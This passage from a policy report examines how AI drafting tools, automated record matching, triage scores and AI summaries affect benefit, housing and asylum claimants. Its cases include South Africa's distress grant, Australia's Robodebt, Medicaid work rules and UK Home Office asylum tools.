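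### Claims that people write with AI

Denise could now ask a chatbot to organise her account of events. The best evidence that this can help comes from the same database of financial complaints, from a time when people probably made most of the decisions. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to March 2024 and used detection software to identify those probably written with AI. After the release of ChatGPT, companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it.

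People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used instrumental variables, as the disability study did with local law firms. Their two instruments were the share of an area's households with internet access and the share of its residents who spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, but neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. The researchers estimated that AI drafting raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9). This estimate depends on those local characteristics having no other effect on relief after 2022, which the earlier data support but cannot prove.

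In three experiments with 1,010 people, participants said they were more likely to offer compensation for a complaint when ChatGPT had edited it for clarity, coherence or professionalism without changing the facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the edits raised their ratings by about 0.3 points. The increase was only 0.17 points when the edited and unedited complaints were equally long, so some of the larger effect may have come from length.

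Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because the people who used it would probably have done worse than others without it. Early use was also highest in areas where more people spoke another language at home. But people without internet access can't get this help, and the study included only people who managed to submit a complaint.

In US federal courts, AI drafting has coincided with worse results. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by people suing without a lawyer, mostly outside the benefits system. It flagged a complaint as likely AI writing if it had sentences of unusually even length, a varied vocabulary and many words that AI models favour. Among complaints not on standard court forms, the share flagged rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

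The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints also showed no sign of winning more often at judgment, although the numbers were very small. They won three of 47 judgments, and the other plaintiffs won 28 of 333.

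Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations but cannot separate them with the data. A chatbot can add citations without adding the specific facts that make a legal claim plausible. It may also encourage people to file weak cases by making filing easier or agreeing that they have been wronged. If weaker cases account for the difference, AI could have helped everyone who used it and still be associated with more dismissals. Shin and colleagues tried to remove this kind of selection and Cohen-Sasson did not, so the two findings are compatible. The decisions also differ, since a company can offer relief to settle a well-written complaint, while a judge must apply a legal test.

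A benefits claim has features of both. A caseworker applies legal criteria, but clear writing makes it easier to see whether a claimant meets them. The court study gives little direct guidance on benefits. In Social Security cases, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, while it rose in most other categories. On standard court forms, which are closer to Denise's questionnaire, flagged complaints contained fewer citations than the others. The growth in self-representation also did not come mainly from the poorest plaintiffs, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42% to 36%.

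People may also send what a chatbot writes without checking it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 accounts posted on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice. Most did not mention checking the advice, and many people seemed to trust it because it sounded like a lawyer's. A chatbot might turn Denise's "I need help with buttons" into "I am unable to dress". If a hospital note recorded that she could put on a jumper, the chatbot's wording could make her look dishonest.

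### When a model reads what a model wrote

Models may favour AI-written text more than human readers do. In an experiment published in 2025, five models chose between a person's description and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. They preferred the model's text by a much wider margin than human judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found that every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The reanalysis did not detect any additional preference among the models for their own writing.

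Research on hiring appears to disagree. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had models compare 2,245 résumés, written by people before AI tools became common, with AI versions. According to a summary in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), models preferred their own versions to the human ones 67% to 82% of the time. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. But a model that picks its own résumé over a person's may prefer AI writing, whichever model produced it. Żatuchin's analysis could distinguish this from self-preference because each model also judged text from the other four.

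The later hiring study also found that AI evaluators favoured applications from certain models regardless of the candidate's quality. If a benefits office used such an evaluator, Denise's result might depend partly on which chatbot she could afford.

These experiments may overstate how much the preference matters for benefits decisions. A model that has to choose between two nearly identical texts can pick the same kind every time even if its preference is very slight. A PIP claim does not compete with another claim in this way, though an application for scarce social housing might. Priest's complaints are closer to a benefits decision because the models judged them one at a time. However, AI had written all 36 versions, so comparing the styles could not reveal a preference for AI over human text. Testing for that preference would require Denise's own words and a faithful AI version of them,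 each in an otherwise identical file.

### What good writing is worth when it is cheap

If everyone can send a polished account, readers can infer less from polish about who qualifies. Something similar happened on the freelance work platform Freelancer.com after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications there. The tool helped weaker writers most, but after its launch, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The fall was larger among experienced employers.

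Employers seem to have turned to evidence that applicants could not generate. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers. A newcomer with no past jobs is much like a claimant with little documentation.

Lending is a closer parallel because lenders weigh a personal account against official records. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to rewrite old loan requests from Prosper, an American website where individuals lent to one another, and simulated how lenders would respond. If lenders carried on as before, they funded loans that would go bad at more than twice the previous rate. If they adapted, they relied more on records such as credit history and regained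 part of their lost return. Borrowers with poor credit benefited less than before from explaining their circumstances, although better writing still helped them. Real lenders might have adapted differently from the simulated ones.

The same thing could happen in group B from the worked example, where people without a supporting letter have a 40% chance of being eligible. Suppose that 60% of eligible and 20% of ineligible people used to send a clear, detailed account of their needs, whether or not they had a letter. The account has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the chance of eligibility for someone without a letter from 40% to 67%. If AI drafting raises the shares to 90% and 75%, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the same account raises the chance only to 44%.

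| Person in group B | Clear account before AI drafting | Clear account after AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Without a letter | 67% | 44% |
| With a letter | 92% | 83% |

At a threshold of 50%, an authority would once have approved 180 of the 300 eligible people without letters, based on their accounts. Afterwards it would approve none of them, although 270 now send a good account. People with letters would still be approved. The decision now depends on the letter because an account can no longer make up for a missing letter, even though the authority has not given letters excess weight.

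Correcting Denise's spelling does not make her account less informative, and a drafting tool that asks how long she takes to dress could make it more informative. An account becomes less informative when a tool supplies convincing details that the claimant never gave it, because an ineligible person can then send the same details. A caseworker could still learn something by asking Denise a question she had not prepared for.

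But checking a record may be cheaper than asking. AI also makes letters and payslips easier to forge, so an authority may come to prefer records it receives directly from an employer, a hospital or the tax office. Denise could not write those records herself, and if she had cooked for cash, some of them would not exist.

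## Database checks and triage scores: the effect of few, many or wrong records

When an authority gets a record directly from an employer or the tax office, the applicant doesn't need a payslip, a lawyer or a persuasive account. The result depends on what institutions have already recorded about the applicant and whether those records are correct. Much of the evidence on record checks comes from real benefit schemes, including two that led to court cases.

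### How a record match works

A match has four steps. Software looks for the applicant in another organization's records, usually by name, date of birth and identity number. It retrieves an entry, such as last month's wages. It then applies a rule to compare the entry with the claim or with a limit. Finally, it pays the claim, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff.

When the match works, Denise has nothing to find, copy or post, and a forger has nothing to fake.

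Each step can also go wrong. If a clerk mistyped a digit of Denise's identity number, the software may find no record, or someone else's wages. If the school was slow to close her payroll entry, she may still appear to have a job. The rule may count her final holiday pay as new earnings. The last step determines who has to sort out the mistake. A member of staff could phone the school, but if the software refuses the claim, Denise has to do it herself.

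When a record is missing, the applicant has to prove that something happened. If a café owner paid Denise in cash, for example, the owner could write a letter confirming it. A wrong record is often harder to challenge because the applicant has to prove that something did not happen. If a database still lists a job that has ended, Denise will have no payslip to prove that she has stopped working there.

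How much a match should count depends on how old the data are. Suppose 1,000 people apply for unemployment benefits, and 200 of them have jobs. An employment database lists 180 of those 200, along with 80 of the other 800, whose jobs ended recently. A match raises the chance that an applicant has a job from 20% to 69%, so it is a good reason to ask questions. But if the authority refuses everyone who matches, it refuses 80 eligible people. If the database were older and listed the same 180 people but 240 of the other 800, most of its 420 matches would be wrong.

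### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help working-age adults through the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people. Applicants must have an income of no more than R624 a month.

Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, described how the state checks applicants' means. Applicants first declare their means in an online form. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then searches the records of the Department of Home Affairs, the tax authority, the Unemployment Insurance Fund and the national student aid scheme. It also asks banks how much money has come into the applicant's account. If the bank's answer conflicts with the databases, the bank's answer prevails.

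A think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules in the High Court in Pretoria and largely won in January 2025. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable because departments did not update them regularly. People stayed on the lists after they were no longer active, and SASSA refused them without checking whether the entry was right or why it existed. The government argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date. Judge Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

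The bank check found real deposits, but the software could not determine what they were for. Some were loans or money applicants had received on someone else's behalf, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). A woman whose sister sends her R700 for a child's school fees would exceed the limit that month. Some families share one account, so a brother's wages could also count against an applicant.

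Estimates of how many people this affects are rough. A 2021 report that the challengers cited estimated that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35%) were wrongly refused. This figure was based on how often people changed jobs and on the age of the employment data, which was one to two years old. Nobody had reinvestigated a sample of refusals, and the grant had different criteria at the time.

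The sharp fall in approvals in 2022 is also weaker evidence of the checks' effect than it seems. Between March and April that year, when new regulations took effect, approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes this to the updated digital process, but the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so the figures give no sign that the checks refused a larger share of applicants.

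#### What a refused applicant could send

The regulations gave refused applicants 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal but barred any evidence that SASSA had not received with the application. Because the application form accepted only what it asked for, applicants could send the tribunal almost nothing. A man whom the unemployment insurance database wrongly listed as employed could not send a letter from his former employer, so the tribunal would review his case using the same wrong entry.

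Documentation privilege is unusual here because it favoured people whose official records happened to be correct and people who had no records. Having the right papers gave applicants no advantage, because they could not submit them. Someone who had never held a formal job had no old entry to disprove. A person earning R2,000 a month in cash could pass every check if they neither banked nor declared it.

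The National Treasury defended the checks, arguing that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and waste, that no other method proves income as reliably as a bank check, and that without one the state would pay people who do not need the money. Twala agreed that safeguards are necessary but found these unreasonable and, in effect, a way to save money by excluding eligible people. He declared the database and bank checks invalid and ruled that appeals must accept new evidence. He also limited "income" to money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments.

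The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. SASSA's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. That assurance is hard to reconcile with a rule against new evidence, which the government had conceded was too narrow. The argument about scale is stronger, though staff would only need to examine the matches that applicants dispute.

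Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before going ahead with its plans for a permanent replacement.

### Robodebt and the burden of disproof

Australia's Robodebt scheme used record matching to check benefits that the state had already paid. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Centrelink asked people to report their income every fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year, so the scheme spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights.

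Suppose a woman works in a hotel for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000. She then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. The identity match is right and so is the tax record. The rule creates the false income. It would have been accurate for someone with the same wage all year, but people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have one.

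The agency wrote to people asking them to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or could not show what they had earned in each fortnight, it could use the averaged figure to calculate a debt. It could do so even if they correctly confirmed their annual total. Some of the debts went back more than five years, so people had to find old payslips or bank statements, and some of their employers had since closed. Centrelink could ask employers for payroll details, and had done so more often before the scheme, but Robodebt shifted that work to the people who might owe the money.

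Of two hotel workers with identical histories, the one who had kept her payslips could therefore clear the debt, while the one who had thrown them away had to repay benefits she had been entitled to. This is an extreme case of giving a missing document too much weight. Someone who reported her income honestly is about as likely to have lost a payslip from five years ago as someone who lied, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, yet the scheme treated the loss as enough to establish a debt.

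In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said that unlawful debts totalling more than A$1.7 billion had been raised against about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

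A fixed rule that anyone could have checked with a pocket calculator did the damage, without any need for machine learning. This was partly because the rule ran automatically on hundreds of thousands of people.

### Medicaid work rules and the cash worker

A record of earnings counted against people in South Africa and Australia, but it counts in their favour under Medicaid's new work rules. The rules apply to most adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the programme's expansion to people on low incomes. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid with the states, sets out the requirements in its *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026). People must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month, which is the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

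States must check compliance when people apply and when they renew, and can check more often. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must send a notice and give the person 30 days to prove that they comply or are exempt. People who do not prove this in time can lose their coverage, although they may reapply at any time.

The federal government wants states to rely on records where they can. Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026) quotes Dan Brillman, a federal official, as saying that people should not have to "track down paperwork" if state data already show that they are working.

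Suppose two cleaners each earn $700 a month, one from a hotel with a payroll and the other in cash from six households. Both meet the requirement, and the table shows what would probably happen to each. The cash worker's side is an inference from the general procedure, because the CMS summary does not specify what evidence of cash pay states must accept.

| Step | Hotel cleaner on a payroll | Cleaner paid in cash |
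|---|---|---|
| State searches wage data | Finds $700 a month | Finds nothing |
| State applies the rule | Above $580, so she complies | Cannot confirm that she complies |
| What she must do | Nothing | Answer a notice within 30 days |
| Possible evidence | None needed | Letters from customers, bank deposits, a diary of her hours |
| If she does nothing | Keeps her coverage | May lose it |

The cash worker has to repeat the same task at every check. If she had a 10% chance of missing each deadline, her chance of missing at least one in a year would be 19% with two checks and 34% with four. The hotel cleaner's risk hardly changes, so more frequent checks would widen the gap between them even if the state weighed every document correctly.

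People who are too ill to work face a similar difference. They are exempt if they are "medically frail", but at least six states will require documents to prove it, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026). The federal rule is also stricter than the law behind it, adding conditions on medical frailty and on when states can accept a person's own word, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026). People who have not been able to afford a doctor may therefore need evidence from one to get insurance.

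The Medicaid work requirement still begins on 1 January 2027, but on 13 November 2026 CMS offered states an optional grace period. States that take it must still check whether people comply, but they can delay denying or ending coverage for people who don't comply but are otherwise eligible, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Landi (2026) reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* that the period lasts until 30 June 2027 and gives states time to test and improve their systems. States have until 11 December to decide whether to take it. At the end of November, it was still unclear when the rules would affect recipients, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026).

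The grace period could be very useful for measuring documentation privilege. A state that checks people without removing them can count how many it would have removed and contact a sample of them to see how many were in fact working or exempt. Nobody did this in South Africa before the refusals began.

### Fast decisions for claims that are easy to verify

Records can also affect how soon someone gets a decision. The US Social Security Administration uses a statistical model to screen new disability applications and select some for a Quick Disability Determination. Under its regulations, a selected claim must have a high probability of success, and the agency must expect to verify the claimant's statements easily and quickly. Examiners in the state agencies decide these claims ahead of others. Claimants do not need to request faster handling, and the criteria for an award stay the same.

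Because the ranking takes into account how quickly a claim can be verified, it depends partly on documentation. Suppose two people have the same advanced cancer. One is treated at a large hospital that can send her records within a day. The other was diagnosed at a small clinic that keeps paper files and answers letters slowly. Both are very likely to get an award, but only the hospital patient's claim is quick to verify. She may have her first payment while the other is still waiting for the clinic to reply.

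This mostly reflects unequal access to records rather than excess weight given to them, because readily available evidence does make a claim faster to decide. There is also a good argument for taking such claims first, since making a dying person wait helps nobody and an examiner who finishes easy claims quickly has more time for difficult ones. Claimants with thin files benefit only if they get that extra time, rather than just waiting behind a longer line of well-documented claims.

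Some evidence on who might miss out comes from a sister programme, Compassionate Allowances, which speeds up claims for a list of severe conditions. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that the agency's software searched for key words in claimants' own descriptions of their conditions, and could miss people whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or misspelled. As with DWP's software for matching medical conditions, copying a diagnosis from a specialist's letter probably helps, so the letter may speed up a claim before anybody at the agency has read it.

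Approval rates alone cannot show whether the quick-decision model is fair, because the model selects claims that are likely to succeed. A better test would compare waiting times for equally ill people with and without a regular doctor.

### Housing scores built on public records

Homelessness services have far fewer homes than applicants, and many in North America have ranked people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which covers housing history, health and social support. A low score can mean not getting a home. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a thousand communities have used the questionnaire. Critics say that it oversimplifies people's needs and is biased against some groups. Staff score the applicant's own answers, so it does not require documents, but it asks people to tell a stranger about matters such as drug use and self-harm.

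Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire in 2020 with a score based mainly on public records. The Allegheny Housing Assessment estimates how likely a person is to suffer certain harms within a year if they remain homeless: a hospital stay for mental illness, a jail booking, and four or more emergency department visits. A higher estimate gives the person higher priority for housing. The change is an improvement for people who find it painful or risky to describe their past.

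A triage score can also be wrong for people with few records. Two men might sleep rough and have the same untreated psychosis. One has been in a local hospital three times. The other is afraid of hospitals, or arrived recently from another state, and the county has almost no records of him. Under the formula for noisy readings, having few records should move his estimate towards the average. But if a model treats "no recorded hospital stays" as "no hospital stays", it can score him well below the average, among people who are coping.

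Testing the model's predictions might not reveal the problem. If the man who avoids hospitals becomes much sicker but still stays away, the county will record no hospital stay the following year either, and his low score will look correct. A model that predicts the use of services can give the same low score to people who need services but never receive them as to people who don't need them.

The county partly allows for this by using an alternative assessment, based on a person's own answers, when it has too little data on them. How well that works depends on whether staff recognise when a file has too little in it. An empty file is easy to spot, but one with two old entries may look complete.

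### Language models as housing assessors

Pokharel and colleagues tested whether language models could do this kind of ranking, using real assessments from St. Louis, Missouri. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who answered the questionnaire between 2021 and 2024. To protect privacy, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

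Researchers gave a model two households' answers at a time and asked which household should have priority for transitional housing, a scarce, longer-term form of support. They repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs and combined the results into a full ranking. Each model produced two rankings from the same data.

The table gives the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The last two columns compare each of a model's rankings with the order from the questionnaire's official scoring.

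| Group | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings | Llama and official score | DeepSeek and official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

Just running the model again could move a household far up or down the list. For young people, DeepSeek's two rankings had almost nothing in common.

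The researchers also examined which answers most influenced the rankings. Missing answers came up repeatedly, but they did not consistently hurt or help a person's ranking. In Llama's rankings of single adults, for example, leaving out the current living arrangement moved people in one direction in the first run and in the opposite direction in the second. The test did not involve documents, but it directly examined how a model handles gaps in a file.

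The researchers also tested whether the models' rankings matched caseworkers' choices more closely than the official scores did. They calculated how often each ranking placed a household that received intensive housing support above one that did not; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the questionnaire scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Caseworkers' choices also depended on which homes were free at the time, so no ranking could have predicted them very well.

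A separate test used ten pairs of household profiles that were already public, so it could include larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model had to give one household transitional housing and the other emergency shelter. When the prompt contained only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven of the eight models favoured the household at lower risk, whereas US homelessness services generally put the most vulnerable first. With other information in the prompt, the models differed considerably. Pokharel and colleagues found them broadly similar to members of the public who had judged the same pairs in an earlier study.

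The models tested were small and old, so these results are a poor guide to what a current frontier model could do. The prompt also described the two services without telling the models to put vulnerable people first, which may explain some of the disagreement with the official scores. It doesn't explain why two runs of the same model disagreed with each other. An office that adopted such a model would need to run it several times before trusting anyone's place on the list.

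### When more records mean more suspicion

The housing and disability examples suggest that people do better with more records. But more records can hurt people in fraud detection and child protection, because those systems search records for signs of trouble. Someone with a long history of using public services has more records in which the software may find them.

Robodebt could raise a false debt against the hotel worker because her employer had reported her wages to the tax office. If the hotel had paid her in cash and reported nothing, there would have been no annual total to average, and so no false debt.

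Matching records finds fraud and error. If someone claims to have no income and a payroll record shows a monthly wage, the authority should ask about it. But the method is much better at catching a payroll employee who forgot to report a pay rise than a cash worker who deliberately hides earnings. Having few records can therefore protect a dishonest claimant, though it can also harm an honest one.

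From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a score trained on past investigations to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and reported in 2023 that it used 315 pieces of information about each person, including their command of Dutch and caseworkers' assessments of them. If caseworkers had looked harder at one group in the past, its members would appear in the data more often as rule-breakers, and a model trained on that data could keep selecting them for investigation.

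Since 2016, Allegheny County's Family Screening Tool has scored reports of child neglect by estimating how likely a child is to be in foster care within two years if the county investigates. It draws on public records, which have included the family's earlier contact with child welfare, the jail and mental health services. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that this amounts to profiling poor families. The county has a record of a mother's therapy if she gets it through a public programme, but not if she pays for it privately, as a wealthier mother can.

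The county can reply that its call screeners could already look up many of the same records, and that a person, not the score, decides whether to investigate. A score may also be more consistent than a tired employee with only a few minutes to search the files. Records can also help a family if they show that earlier allegations came to nothing. But none of this removes the difference between the two mothers, because no model can take account of treatment that the county has no record of.

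In the same county, a record of a mental health stay can therefore raise both a woman's priority for housing and suspicion of her as a parent. Both uses may be justified, since serious illness can increase a person's need for a home and the risk to a child. But she cannot easily choose which agency learns of the stay. If she avoids treatment for fear of an investigation, she will have less on file when she needs housing.

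## What changes when a caseworker works with an AI tool

Even when a person makes the final decision, as in Allegheny County and at DWP, a tool can change how much weight caseworkers give to documents, because it can affect what they read, what they ask the claimant and which answer they start from.

These effects can add up. If a tool omitted Denise's account of getting dressed from its summary and then suggested a refusal, her case manager would need a reason to disagree, and the best one might be in that account.

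A trial in Colorado tested AI-drafted questions on real unemployment claims, the UK Home Office has studied AI summaries of asylum interviews, and the most useful recent experiment on AI suggestions concerned food benefits. None of these studies compared claimants who had documents with those who did not.

### Drafting questions about unemployment claims

In the United States, people can generally claim unemployment insurance if they lost their job through no fault of their own and had earned enough before losing it. An adjudicator at the state agency compares the worker's account with the employer's and sends follow-up questions if the two accounts conflict or leave something out.

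The wording of a question can reduce or increase documentation privilege. Suppose a care worker writes only that she quit because the night shifts weren't safe. A lawyer would have explained what the danger was, whom she told and what they did about it. She can supply the same facts without a lawyer if the adjudicator asks about them. But if the adjudicator asks for a copy of her written complaint, she needs to have complained in writing and kept a copy.

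*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the researchers built with Colorado's labour department to draft these questions. One language model reads both accounts and lists topics to follow up. The adjudicator chooses among them and can add instructions, and a second model drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. The researchers trained the second model on 46,000 examples based on questions that experienced adjudicators had asked. The model would probably copy their habits, including any habit of asking for documents before explanations.

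Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. They handled ten claims a week, using the tool every other week. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, so the researchers could compare drafts for the same case. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, which left 788 drafts instead of 800. Six quality reviewers then chose which draft in each pair they would rather send, without knowing whether a person or the tool had written it.

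The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster with it, but on complicated claims, editing took up the time they had saved. They sent follow-up questions in 87% of claims with or without the tool, but the average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3 when they used it. Reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with AI help.

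All eight adjudicators still rated the tool useful, although only half thought it saved time. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the original questions. But they preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals by a wider margin, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators had no backlog to clear, and they may have been more skilled than average or have taken more care because they were in a trial. An agency that compared the tool only with its own past work would have credited the tool with an improvement that people also achieved without it.

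The tool may have made adjudicators more consistent. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts to drafts adjudicators wrote alone. Their unassisted drafts were clearly worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Consistency would matter to the care worker, who cannot choose her adjudicator and may not know what to volunteer if the adjudicator doesn't ask. However, the result depends on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey about the tool.

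Because the claims were old, nobody sent the new questions to claimants, so the trial did not measure whether better questions would have changed any awards or how many rounds of questions or appeals would have followed. The researchers made sure the sample included claimants of different races, ethnicities, genders and preferred languages, but they reported differences only between adjudicators. They did not compare claimants by those characteristics, by whether they had a representative, or by what documents they had. An extra question could bring out the fact that wins a claim with little evidence, but an unrepresented claimant could also misunderstand it.

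The project has won an award for promising AI pilots, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*. A trial on live claims that recorded claimants' answers and the benefits they were granted would be a better guide to how the tool affects them.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

People who flee a country often leave without papers, so an asylum claim can depend almost entirely on what the applicant says in an interview. The transcript may run to 50 pages or more. The UK Home Office, which decides these claims, uses a language model to summarize the transcripts for caseworkers.

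The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used AI summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies the task took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers logged their own times, and the department chose the two participating offices because they were available.

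Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The department later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about good summaries, but it can't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad one, because the specialists had removed those.

Even with the worst summaries gone, about six of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the information. Most respondents (77%) said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to search the transcript for its source.

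#### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published that October by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The investigation found that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and that the department does not tell applicants when it has used AI to summarise their case.

Specialists now check only a small sample. Between April and July, they checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. In the first check, 22% failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists then rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have applied a different standard. More importantly, almost every bad summary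 now reaches a caseworker, whereas in the pilot the specialists tried to remove them all.

The failure rate may also miss some serious omissions. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's marking rule, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it. A specialist might still mark a summary with a major omission as not useful, but an accurate, readable summary could pass without the fact the claim depends on.

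Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that police detained her twice and the second time asked about her brother by name. A summary that mentions only "detention by police" is accurate but leaves out the best evidence that the police were looking for her family. If her file also contains a doctor's report that records both detentions, the caseworker has another chance to notice that the summary is incomplete. The tool summarises interview transcripts, so the doctor's report would presumably reach the caseworker in full.

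As an invented example, suppose the summary drops an important detail in 10% of cases and the caseworker then misses it in the transcript half the time. If the claimant has no other evidence, the caseworker misses the detail in 5% of cases. If she also has a report that repeats the detail, and the caseworker overlooks it there one time in ten, that falls to 0.5%. The report protects her from the tool's mistakes even if the caseworker gives it exactly the weight it deserves.

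The Home Office's main answer is that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament this in April and said that quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every supporting document (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). But as Illingworth points out, those checks do not cover the summary, and the 23 minutes saved came from the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts. Caseworkers could save that time and still read everything if the summary helps them read the full transcript faster. If they skim the transcript instead, the summary has partly replaced the evidence. The pilot did not distinguish between these possibilities.

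According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and reported by Electronic Immigration Network, the summaries "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". An index pointing to passages in the transcript would carry less risk, because the caseworker would read the applicant's own words.

The Home Office has a second tool that finds and summarises official information about applicants' home countries. Pilot users spent 37 minutes less per case on this research. Caseworkers use this information to judge whether an account is plausible, so a mistake by the tool could also do the most harm to applicants with no evidence beyond their own account.

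More evidence may become available. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

### Following a suggestion or overruling it

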